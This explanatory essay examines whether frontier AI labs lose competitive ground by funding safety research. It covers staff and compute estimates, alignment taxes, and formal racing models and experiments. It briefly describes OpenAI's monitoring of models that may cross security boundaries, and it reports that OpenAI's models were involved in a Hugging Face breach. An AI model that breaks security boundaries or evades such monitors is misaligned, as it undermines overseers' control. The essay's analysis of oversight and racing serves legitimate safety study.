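# Investing in AI safety research: its competitive cost, the effect of publishing, and the coordination it needs

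## What counts as investing in safety research, and what it can cost

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. It includes alignment, the effort to make a system do what its developers and users intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It also includes testing for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving operators or breaking into other computers. Universities, charities and governments pay for some of this work, but much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Those companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and when one assigns researchers or processors to safety, it can't use them at the same time to make its next model stronger. People who run these companies, have left them or study them disagree about whether a company that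 does this falls behind those that don't.

### Research, safeguards, delays and restrictions

Capability research is work to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. An example would be a training method that reached the same score on a programming test with half the computing power. An example of safety research is a paper that a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in December 2023. Fortune (2024) summarised its experiments as getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. If models become more able than the people who supervise them, those people will be in the weaker model's position. The team wanted to know whether supervision could still work.

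A safeguard is a protection that a developer applies to a particular model or product, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. The system covers training and tests in which a capable model has access to software tools, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. Designing such a monitor took research, but running it is not research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes an expense that recurs with every training run the system covers. The cost of a research finding, by contrast, does not depend on how many models later use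 it.

A delay loses a developer time, but it is separate from safety research, since a developer can do either without the other. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put off pre-training its next model until January. Pre-training is the long opening stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly delays". In practice, delay and safety research often come together. OpenAI paused part of its training in 2026 after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's own models had been involved. During the pause, OpenAI hardened and attack-tested its research environments, and let some other research workloads resume under stronger controls.

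Finally, a developer can restrict what customers do with a model. Anthropic has insisted on red lines against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A restriction costs the company the business it turns away, and that loss would be the same if the company employed no safety researchers.

The line between safety and capability research is hard to draw. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the answers they prefer. Alignment researchers developed the technique to make models follow human intentions, but it also turned a raw text predictor into something people would pay for. Companies have reason to count more work as safety research. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which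 would include a good deal of ordinary quality control. A narrower test counts work as safety research if its purpose is to find out how a system might do harm or how to stop it, regardless of the team's name or what else the work produces.

### Who invests, and in what

The investors that matter most for competition are the frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. The American and British developers mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Universities run their own projects, largely on grants, and train most of the people these companies later hire. Nonprofit institutes do research and act as outside examiners. Two of them, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the behaviour of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web. Governments give grants and run testing bodies such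 as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Investing in safety research means providing staff, computing power, money and access to models, and a shortage of one can waste the others. In 2023, OpenAI set up its "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI more capable than all of humanity. The team had well-known leaders and a public promise of computing power. Sources told Fortune that the company turned down the team's requests for that power, and that the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

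Access matters most to researchers outside the companies. A university group can study a model whose developer has released its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it operates. To study the strongest closed models, the group needs the developer's permission, and perhaps a version without the usual filters. Granting this access costs the developer little money but exposes secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's.

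### How much developers invest

Nobody outside the companies has a good figure for how many of their employees work on safety. The labs declined to give personnel statistics to the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) for her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate from public sources. Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

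Glass.ai got the number by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff who do safety-related work, including alignment, security, and efforts to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also included people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounty schemes (which pay outsiders to report flaws) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. The count therefore misses staff who leave no public trace, as Olson concedes, and includes people whom few would call safety researchers.

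Three of the four companies said the estimate was too low, but none offered its own. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI said its teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind described its team as extensive. xAI did not respond. Anthropic's objection to the method is fair, since a count of job titles misses an engineer who spends a third of the week on safety. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim while the companies do not publish their own numbers.

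*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which covers the legal fight between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, reports that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, described one group for guardrails and evaluations, one for the company's framework on dangerous capabilities, one for alignment, one for the document that sets out how models should behave, and others for investigations. The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the Glass.ai estimate of 373 people across Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. After subtracting OpenAI's 200 and the 119 at Anthropic, only 54 remain for xAI and DeepMind together, though DeepMind alone has a workforce of about 4,000. It is far more likely that the two counts use different definitions of safety work, or that Glass.ai's crawl missed many people, than that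 both are right.

A narrower definition of safety work gives a much smaller number. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, and that about 16 were left. OpenAI hired more people in the two years between his count and Kolter's, but much of the difference must come from the definition. Kolter's list includes guardrails for today's chatbot, which Kokotajlo would not have counted.

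There is even less public information about computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the superalignment team, but Fortune reported that it never kept the pledge. In 2026, while the training of its Astra model was slowed down, Altman said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems. In the remark, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter thezvi, Altman gave no figure and did not separate the compute for research from the compute for monitoring, which is a safeguard.

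Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that by late November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. The increase in safety research is probably smaller than the apparent doubling from the 119 that Glass.ai had found in March, because the same programme also includes computing clusters that are harder to break into, in-house replacements for outside software, and repairs to internal systems, where the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This work is sensible, but most of it is not safety research.

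These numbers can't be compared to show which company invests more. Glass.ai estimated how many people held certain jobs on a given date, Anthropic announced how many were changing jobs, and Altman was talking about processors. The two 20% figures match only by coincidence, since the one for monitoring is an addition to the computing power that particular work needs, while the one in the old pledge was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had. Headcount is also a poor guide to results, because a dozen safety researchers with enough computing power might achieve more than a hundred without it. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding. She uses it as an example of a small effort that brought a company a lot of good press, but the work also won a Nobel Prize.

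### Spending is not the same as falling behind

The competitive cost of safety research is what an organisation loses relative to its peers by funding it, which is separate from the amount it spends. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a rival with a better model wins over customers, investors and the best researchers. She is writing about delay, but safety research would do the same damage if it took enough resources away from the next model.

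An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison with peers matters. Two firms each have 100 units of computing power a month, and each needs 950 units to train its next model.

| Who spends 5 units a month on safety research | Firm A finishes after | Firm B finishes after | A's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | level |
| Firm A only | 10 months | 9.5 months | half a month behind |
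| Both firms | 10 months | 10 months | level |

Firm A spends the same 5 units in the last two cases but loses ground only when it spends them alone. How much half a month matters depends on how close the race is. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart in many cases, and Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

Firms that devote equal amounts of computing power to safety can still lose ground to competitors. Two American firms that both set aside the 5 units stay level with each other but lose half a month to a Chinese firm that doesn't. The same amount also slows a small firm more than a large one. A company with 20 units a month that sets aside 5 for safety would need a third more time to finish its model, while the large firms would need about a twentieth more. If each firm instead sets aside the same percentage of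 its computing power, small firms are not slowed more than large ones.

### Leike's three alignment taxes

Part of the cost of safety comes from aligning the model itself. An alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike divided this tax into three types when he led alignment work at OpenAI.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation when OpenAI trained it to follow users' instructions, though the developers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike proposed measuring this tax in computing power. If alignment lowers a model's performance on a task, and the developer must use *T*% more computing power when running the model to restore it, the tax is *T*%. A model that always has to make two attempts and keep the better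 one has a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%, because it makes three extra attempts on a tenth of the tasks. (Leike writes 40%, which counts the original attempt as an extra.) The tax can be negative, since alignment training has sometimes raised scores.

A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing power, software and payment for the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought that most of this did not depend on the model's size, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. The tax is therefore close to the fixed bill in the example above, which is a smaller burden for a company with more computing power. However, he added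 that an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pre-trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. Once OpenAI could reuse its code and data, three months were enough for a pretty good model. Leike did not expect the improvement to continue automatically, because at some point the techniques that align today's models will stop working on more capable ones, and the time a developer spends building new techniques will add to the delay before release.

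Each alignment tax helps rivals differently. Customers notice a weaker model, a large development bill leaves less money for other projects, and time spent on alignment gives competitors a chance to release first. The relative importance of these taxes changes when there is no market. In Leike's example, a company uses an AI system only for alignment research. There are no customers to lose, so a performance tax matters much less, but a long wait for the system could still leave safety work trailing behind capabilities.

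Investing in safety research is different from paying an alignment tax, which applies to a model that a developer has chosen to align. Money spent on research may not affect any product for years, but it may then lead to a method that lowers the alignment tax on every later model.

### When rivals can use the results

Some of those later models will belong to competitors. A spillover is the part of one organisation's research results that others can use without paying for it, and free riding means using others' research while doing less of one's own. Suppose that Firm A spends 50 units over ten months on research that produces a method saving any user 30 units on the next model. If A keeps the method secret, it finishes between five and six days after B. If it publishes, B also saves 30 units, and A finishes about two weeks behind. Together the two firms have gained 60 units from research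 that took 50, so it was worth doing, but neither would do it for its own 30, and each would prefer the other to do it. This is the usual economics of a public good, and it leaves out what a firm might gain from publishing, such as recruits or a better reputation. Amodei expects Anthropic to reduce risk across the industry partly by publishing safety methods that other companies can then adopt.

### Three views

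One view is that competition discourages safety research. On this view, companies that invest in safety have fewer resources left to compete with, so they fall behind, or they foresee this and cut back on safety. Jan Leike seemed to describe this pressure from the inside when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Amodei holds the most prominent version of the opposite view, that such research benefits the company that does it. His strategy, which he calls the Race to the Top, is to make companies compete on safety so that rivals copy good practice. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice after candidates who had turned them down gave it as their reason. He does not deny that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but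 he thinks people underestimate the strong pull in the other direction.

The remaining view is that much of what companies call safety research is ordinary business. A model that follows instructions sells better than one that doesn't, and a reputation for responsibility is valuable. Olson leans toward this view when she writes that the companies' grand statements about human welfare often come from efforts to claim the moral high ground over rivals. If so, a firm may well profit from its "safety" budget, but that profit is weak evidence that research that only prevents harm would also be profitable.

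Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how long safety research delays a developer. A delay of days would hardly justify the fear of losing out to rivals, but few companies would accept a delay of months alone for long. Publishing the research could help rivals, or it could bring the publisher staff and influence worth more than what it gives away. Universities and nonprofits have no model to sell, so it is unclear whether safety research puts them at any competitive disadvantage, though they do compete for grants and people. Even a developer that can do the research on its own may need an agreement with its rivals to wait for the results without falling behind.

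## The view that competition punishes safety research

The claim that a firm investing alone in safety research falls behind follows from four premises, none of which assumes that anyone at the firm is careless or greedy. A developer has limited computing power, money and skilled staff, so it can give more to safety research only by giving less to other work. The developer that first builds a much more powerful system takes most of the reward. Safety research does not help a developer build that system sooner. A serious accident harms everyone, including firms that took care to avoid one.

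If all of this is true, a firm that funds safety research slows itself down but gets only part of the benefit, because a lower chance of disaster also helps its rivals and the public. Each firm then invests less than it would without rivals, even if every firm would prefer that they all invest more. A firm that invests more anyway is less likely to win, which makes it more likely that somebody less careful builds the most powerful system.

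Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They discuss "responsible development", which includes safety research, testing, delaying a release and abandoning a project that turns out to be too dangerous. They doubted that firms would always recover the cost through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. Markets do often reward safety. OpenAI's summary of the argument, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), notes that nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes. But a buyer can judge brakes more easily than a neural network, and a firm loses little when its product harms people who never bought it, unless the law makes it pay. To see how bad things could get, Askell and colleagues assumed that firms cared only about profit, though they did not believe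 this. They also limited the argument to cases where the first mover has at least a moderate advantage.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) had already put the argument in mathematical form. It models *n* teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

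Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n* from the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they choose full safety.

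Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then counts for more than risk-taking. Knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous, since a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. More teams usually add danger, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

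### Splitting a budget

In that model, a precaution always reduces speed by the same amount. Research is easier to picture as a share of a budget. Suppose each of *n* firms has a budget of 1 and spends a share *q* on safety and the rest on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and a win is safe with probability *q*. Each firm tries to maximize its chance of a safe win.

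Write *V* for the combined speed of a firm's rivals. The firm's chance of a safe win is then

*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *V*).

Raising *q* a little makes a win safer, which is a proportional gain of 1/*q*. It also slows the firm, a proportional loss of 1/(1 − *q*), but the total speed in the race falls as well, which gives back 1/(1 − *q* + *V*). At the best choice the gain equals the net loss:

1/*q* = 1/(1 − *q*) − 1/(1 − *q* + *V*).

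All the firms face the same problem, so look for the case where they choose the same *q*. The total speed is then *n*(1 − *q*), and the right-hand side becomes (*n* − 1)/(*n*(1 − *q*)). Multiplying out gives *n*(1 − *q*) = (*n* − 1)*q*, and therefore

*q* = *n*/(2*n* − 1).

When two firms compete, each gives 2/3 of its budget to safety. The share falls to 3/5 with three firms and 5/9 with five. A firm without rivals could give almost everything to safety, since it would win however slowly it progressed. The first rival therefore causes most of the fall in the safety share, and further rivals never push it below one half.

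With two firms, the cost of acting alone looks like this:

| What the firms do | A's safety share | B's safety share | A's chance of a safe win | B's chance of a safe win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose what is best for themselves | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| A invests more and B does not react | 90% | 67% | 21% | 51% |
| Both invest more | 90% | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| B then cheats | 90% | 77% | 27% | 54% |

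Both firms would gain if both invested 90%, but neither has a reason to do so alone, and each has a reason to invest less once the other invests 90%. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for firms to cooperate on safety, and most of them correspond to numbers in the table. It helps if firms gain a lot from cooperating (here, 12 points each), lose little if a rival cheats (A loses 18 points), and gain little from cheating (B gains 9). It also helps if everyone does badly when all of them cheat, and if the firms trust each other.

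A smaller step can benefit a firm even without an agreement, provided that its rival sees the step and believes it is permanent. A firm needs less speed against a slower opponent, so the rival moves some of its own budget to safety. In this example, if A commits to 72% before B chooses, B's best reply is 68%, and A's chance of a safe win rises from 33.3% to 33.7%. B gains about three points without committing to anything. If A spent the same amount on safety in secret, B would not react, and A's chance would fall to 32.9%.

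In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) used a fuller model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. They too found that a credible commitment to slower, safer development leads rivals to slow down and can leave every firm better off. This qualifies the claim that competition punishes the first firm to prioritize safety. But the effect depends on credibility, and a firm needs much longer to build a reputation for maintaining its research budget than to cut that budget.

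### More rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to spend more of it on speed, which raises the risk. They also found that above a critical market size, firms expect to lose rather than gain from reaching AGI, yet they still race. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, an executive can warn of disaster, ask for regulation and keep building without being a hypocrite, because a rule that binds every firm would free the company from a race it can't leave on its own.

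A year earlier, one of the same economists had found that extra competitors have the opposite effect. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two players, and adding more makes the group less reckless. This result and the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found show that more firms mean more danger only in some models. The finding that danger rises when a second firm joins the first is much more robust. Frontier AI already has more than one developer, so a merger between two of them would reduce the danger less than the simplest models imply, unless it left only one.

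### A disaster that would ruin every firm

The prospect of a disaster that would hurt all firms can also hold them back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate *g*, more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

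The firms can race or pace themselves, which means slowing down so that safety keeps up. Fudenberg and Koh ask which is an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing course alone. The answer depends on the "effective hazard", a constant rate of disaster equivalent to the risk a racing firm runs when it starts from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
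| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | The extra growth from racing is worth more than the risk, even to two firms that could pace together |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | Pacing together is better for both, but a firm whose rival always races does best to race too |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does |

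Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Two level firms that pace together earn 0.40 for each unit of their initial rate of profit. If they race, they earn about 0.345. A leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns 0.340. Slowing down first reduces a firm's earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep both firms racing when each expects the other to race. The loss from racing instead of pacing together is about ten times as large.

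Neither firm in this model can fund safety research, and the threshold rises at the same rate whatever they do. The results are therefore about slowing down, and do not show that a firm loses its position by funding research. They do show that the research matters to the race, because faster safety progress makes pacing an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions. But if the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

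Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, some months after building it, the firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that knowledge adds danger, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what a rival does, so they can use information only to work out how much risk they must take to win. Real developers compete for years and can also use information to notice cheating and respond to it, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether they should be open about their internal models.

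Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a firm faces the same catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so the size of the catastrophe drops out of its decision and only the fear of coming second remains. Tan calls the conditions in which firms deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough risk rules out permanent racing.

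The main disagreement is over whether one firm's restraint makes a disaster less likely. Fudenberg and Koh argue that it does if the firm is in the lead, because the danger comes from the most capable system. In Tan's model, if one firm waits, another deploys instead. Both can be right about different firms, since a clear leader has some power to make everyone safer, while a firm that is behind or in a close race has very little.

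### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified two causes of racing: labs compete for a commercial prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. In the model, three labs race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Gan took the race's length of 18 months and its 75% chance of ending in catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing down reduces the danger by giving safety research more time before each new capability arrives.

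A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For a racing lab, the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ is how strongly the prize favours arriving early. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from neglect of the danger to other labs, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the labs had to follow one common rule, the hurdle would be only 0.25% a month.

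| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule sets the share for all | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the average is 44%, so the contest is no longer the larger cause.

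These percentages depend on an assumption about how strongly labs compete. Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend 50% on capability research, so the calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that spending, but not whether the real contest is that strong. Under these assumptions, the risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

Gan's equations can also show what a lab loses by acting alone. If one lab cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. The restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty.

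Investing in safety research is a far smaller step. Suppose a lab raises its safety share from 5% to 10% and takes the increase entirely from capability research. If its rivals continue at full speed, it finishes about 18 days after them, and its chance of the prize drops from 33.3% to 32.3%. This is a competitive disadvantage, as the pessimistic view predicts, but a late delivery of chips could easily help or hurt a company as much.

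The lab might avoid this competitive disadvantage. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, but notes that a lab free to choose would move computing power from customers into safety, because the model doesn't count revenue from customers. Competition in this model punishes arriving late, so it punishes safety research only if that research makes a lab late. When Gan sets the safety share at 25% for all three labs, they respond by raising capability research to 75%, which uses all their remaining computing power. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but the labs' faster pace offsets part of the improvement.

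### How people play the race

Theoretical models assume that firms calculate their best move, whereas experiments can show what people choose. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately (2.4 rather than 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe). The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

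The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who came second faced no such risk.

These rules strongly encourage Unsafe play. In a nine-round race under the highest risk, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe takes the whole prize, with a 10% chance of a setback. If both players always choose Safe, they get 50 each. It is therefore unsurprising that every group often played Unsafe, and this shows little about how people would act if the rules encouraged it less.

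The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their rival. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were roughly 85% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later.

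The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on what the player had just done. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed. The researchers found all these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested on new players.

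In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game in races of two to five players. They found no steady change in Unsafe play as the group grew from three to five. Models that could recall the rules were often poor at tracking the race or calculating the payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

The human results do support one part of the pessimistic view, that people respond to carelessness by being careless themselves. They provide less evidence about research, because choosing Safe in the game means accepting slower progress that round without gaining knowledge that would make later rounds safer. Gaining such knowledge is the main reason for a company to pay for safety research.

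### If a premise fails

Any company's resources are limited at a given moment, but safety research doesn't have to come out of capability research. A company can serve fewer customers, as in Gan's example, or raise more money. It then loses revenue or its founders own a smaller stake, but it may keep its place in the race. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because there is room for both kinds of work, but beyond the critical market size they make it more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's results don't depend on limited resources. Development is free in their model, and the firms still race when the risk is low.

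Much more depends on whether the fastest company profits most. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company in a market often does not, because later entrants can copy its research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the regulations to settle. AI development may also have no end point, in which case a company that loses a month can catch up. Suppose that the loser of the race values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, as in Armstrong's model, instead of being ruined by it. The safety share in the budget example then becomes *n*/(*n* + (*n* − 1)*e*). For two firms, it rises from 67% when *e* is 1 to 80% when *e* is one half, and approaches 100% as *e* approaches zero.

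Firms could lower enmity deliberately. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that the firms value 60% as much as their own gains, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625, and the leading firm can take more safety precautions. In Gan's model, too, most of the haste disappears when speed has no effect on who gets the prize. A little remains because each lab still ignores the danger it adds for the others.

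The argument depends less than it seems to on the premise that harm falls on everyone. In the budget example, a firm cares only about its own safe win, and it still cuts safety to compete. Participants in the experiment chose Unsafe even though each would bear the setback alone. Making the careless firm liable for the harm would help. In Tan's two-player model, the suicide region disappears once a firm's liability reaches twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which is the full loss to both. Shared harm can also favour safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is possible because both firms want to avoid the same disaster.

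That leaves the premise that safety research adds no speed, which is the easiest to test in the budget example. Let a fraction *k* of safety effort also make the firm faster, as feedback from human raters did when it made language models more useful. The firm's speed is now 1 − *q* + *kq*, or 1 − (1 − *k*)*q*. This is the original problem with (1 − *k*)*q* in place of *q*, so the firm chooses (1 − *k*)*q* = *n*/(2*n* − 1). Its safety share is therefore the smaller of 1 and

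*n* / ((2*n* − 1)(1 − *k*)).

With two firms, an overlap of one tenth raises the share from 67% to 74%, and an overlap of one third removes the conflict, since each firm then does best by putting its whole budget into safety. For the same result, three firms need an overlap of two fifths and five need four ninths. An overlap of one half is enough for any number of firms. The same correction applies to Armstrong's model, where the level of safety for uninformed teams becomes μ/(*en*(1 − *k*)).

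A firm that holds back a finished model until the research catches up loses that time however useful the research is, so an overlap would not change the reasons to race for the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe. Competition could therefore let a company fund a lot of safety research but still punish it for waiting to use the results.

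## The view that safety research pays the firm that does it

The racing models assume that safety research lowers the chance of disaster, but they leave out any staff, customers or money it might attract. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic on the belief that it does attract them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the company set out to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially. If he is right, a developer could gain more than it loses by investing in safety research even when its rivals don't.

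### How a race to the top would work

The strategy in Amodei's Race to the Top depends on rivals copying a responsible practice because it attracts researchers, and sometimes customers or good press. In the November sequel, Amodei adds that a company's published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. He also says the strategy is meant to change what other companies do, not to rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

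The reward would not have to be large. In Gan's model, a lab gives 5% of its computing power to safety research. With 5% more computing power, it could double that research without cutting anything else. The added research would pay for itself if the resulting reputation brought in enough extra revenue or investment to buy that computing power.

How long the reward lasts depends on how quickly rivals copy the practice. Once they have adopted it, they are as attractive to recruits and customers as the company that started it, but they also bear the same cost, so no company is at a disadvantage. The faster rivals copy, the safer the industry becomes and the less the pioneer profits. A company that wants both a safer industry and a lasting profit has to keep finding new practices.

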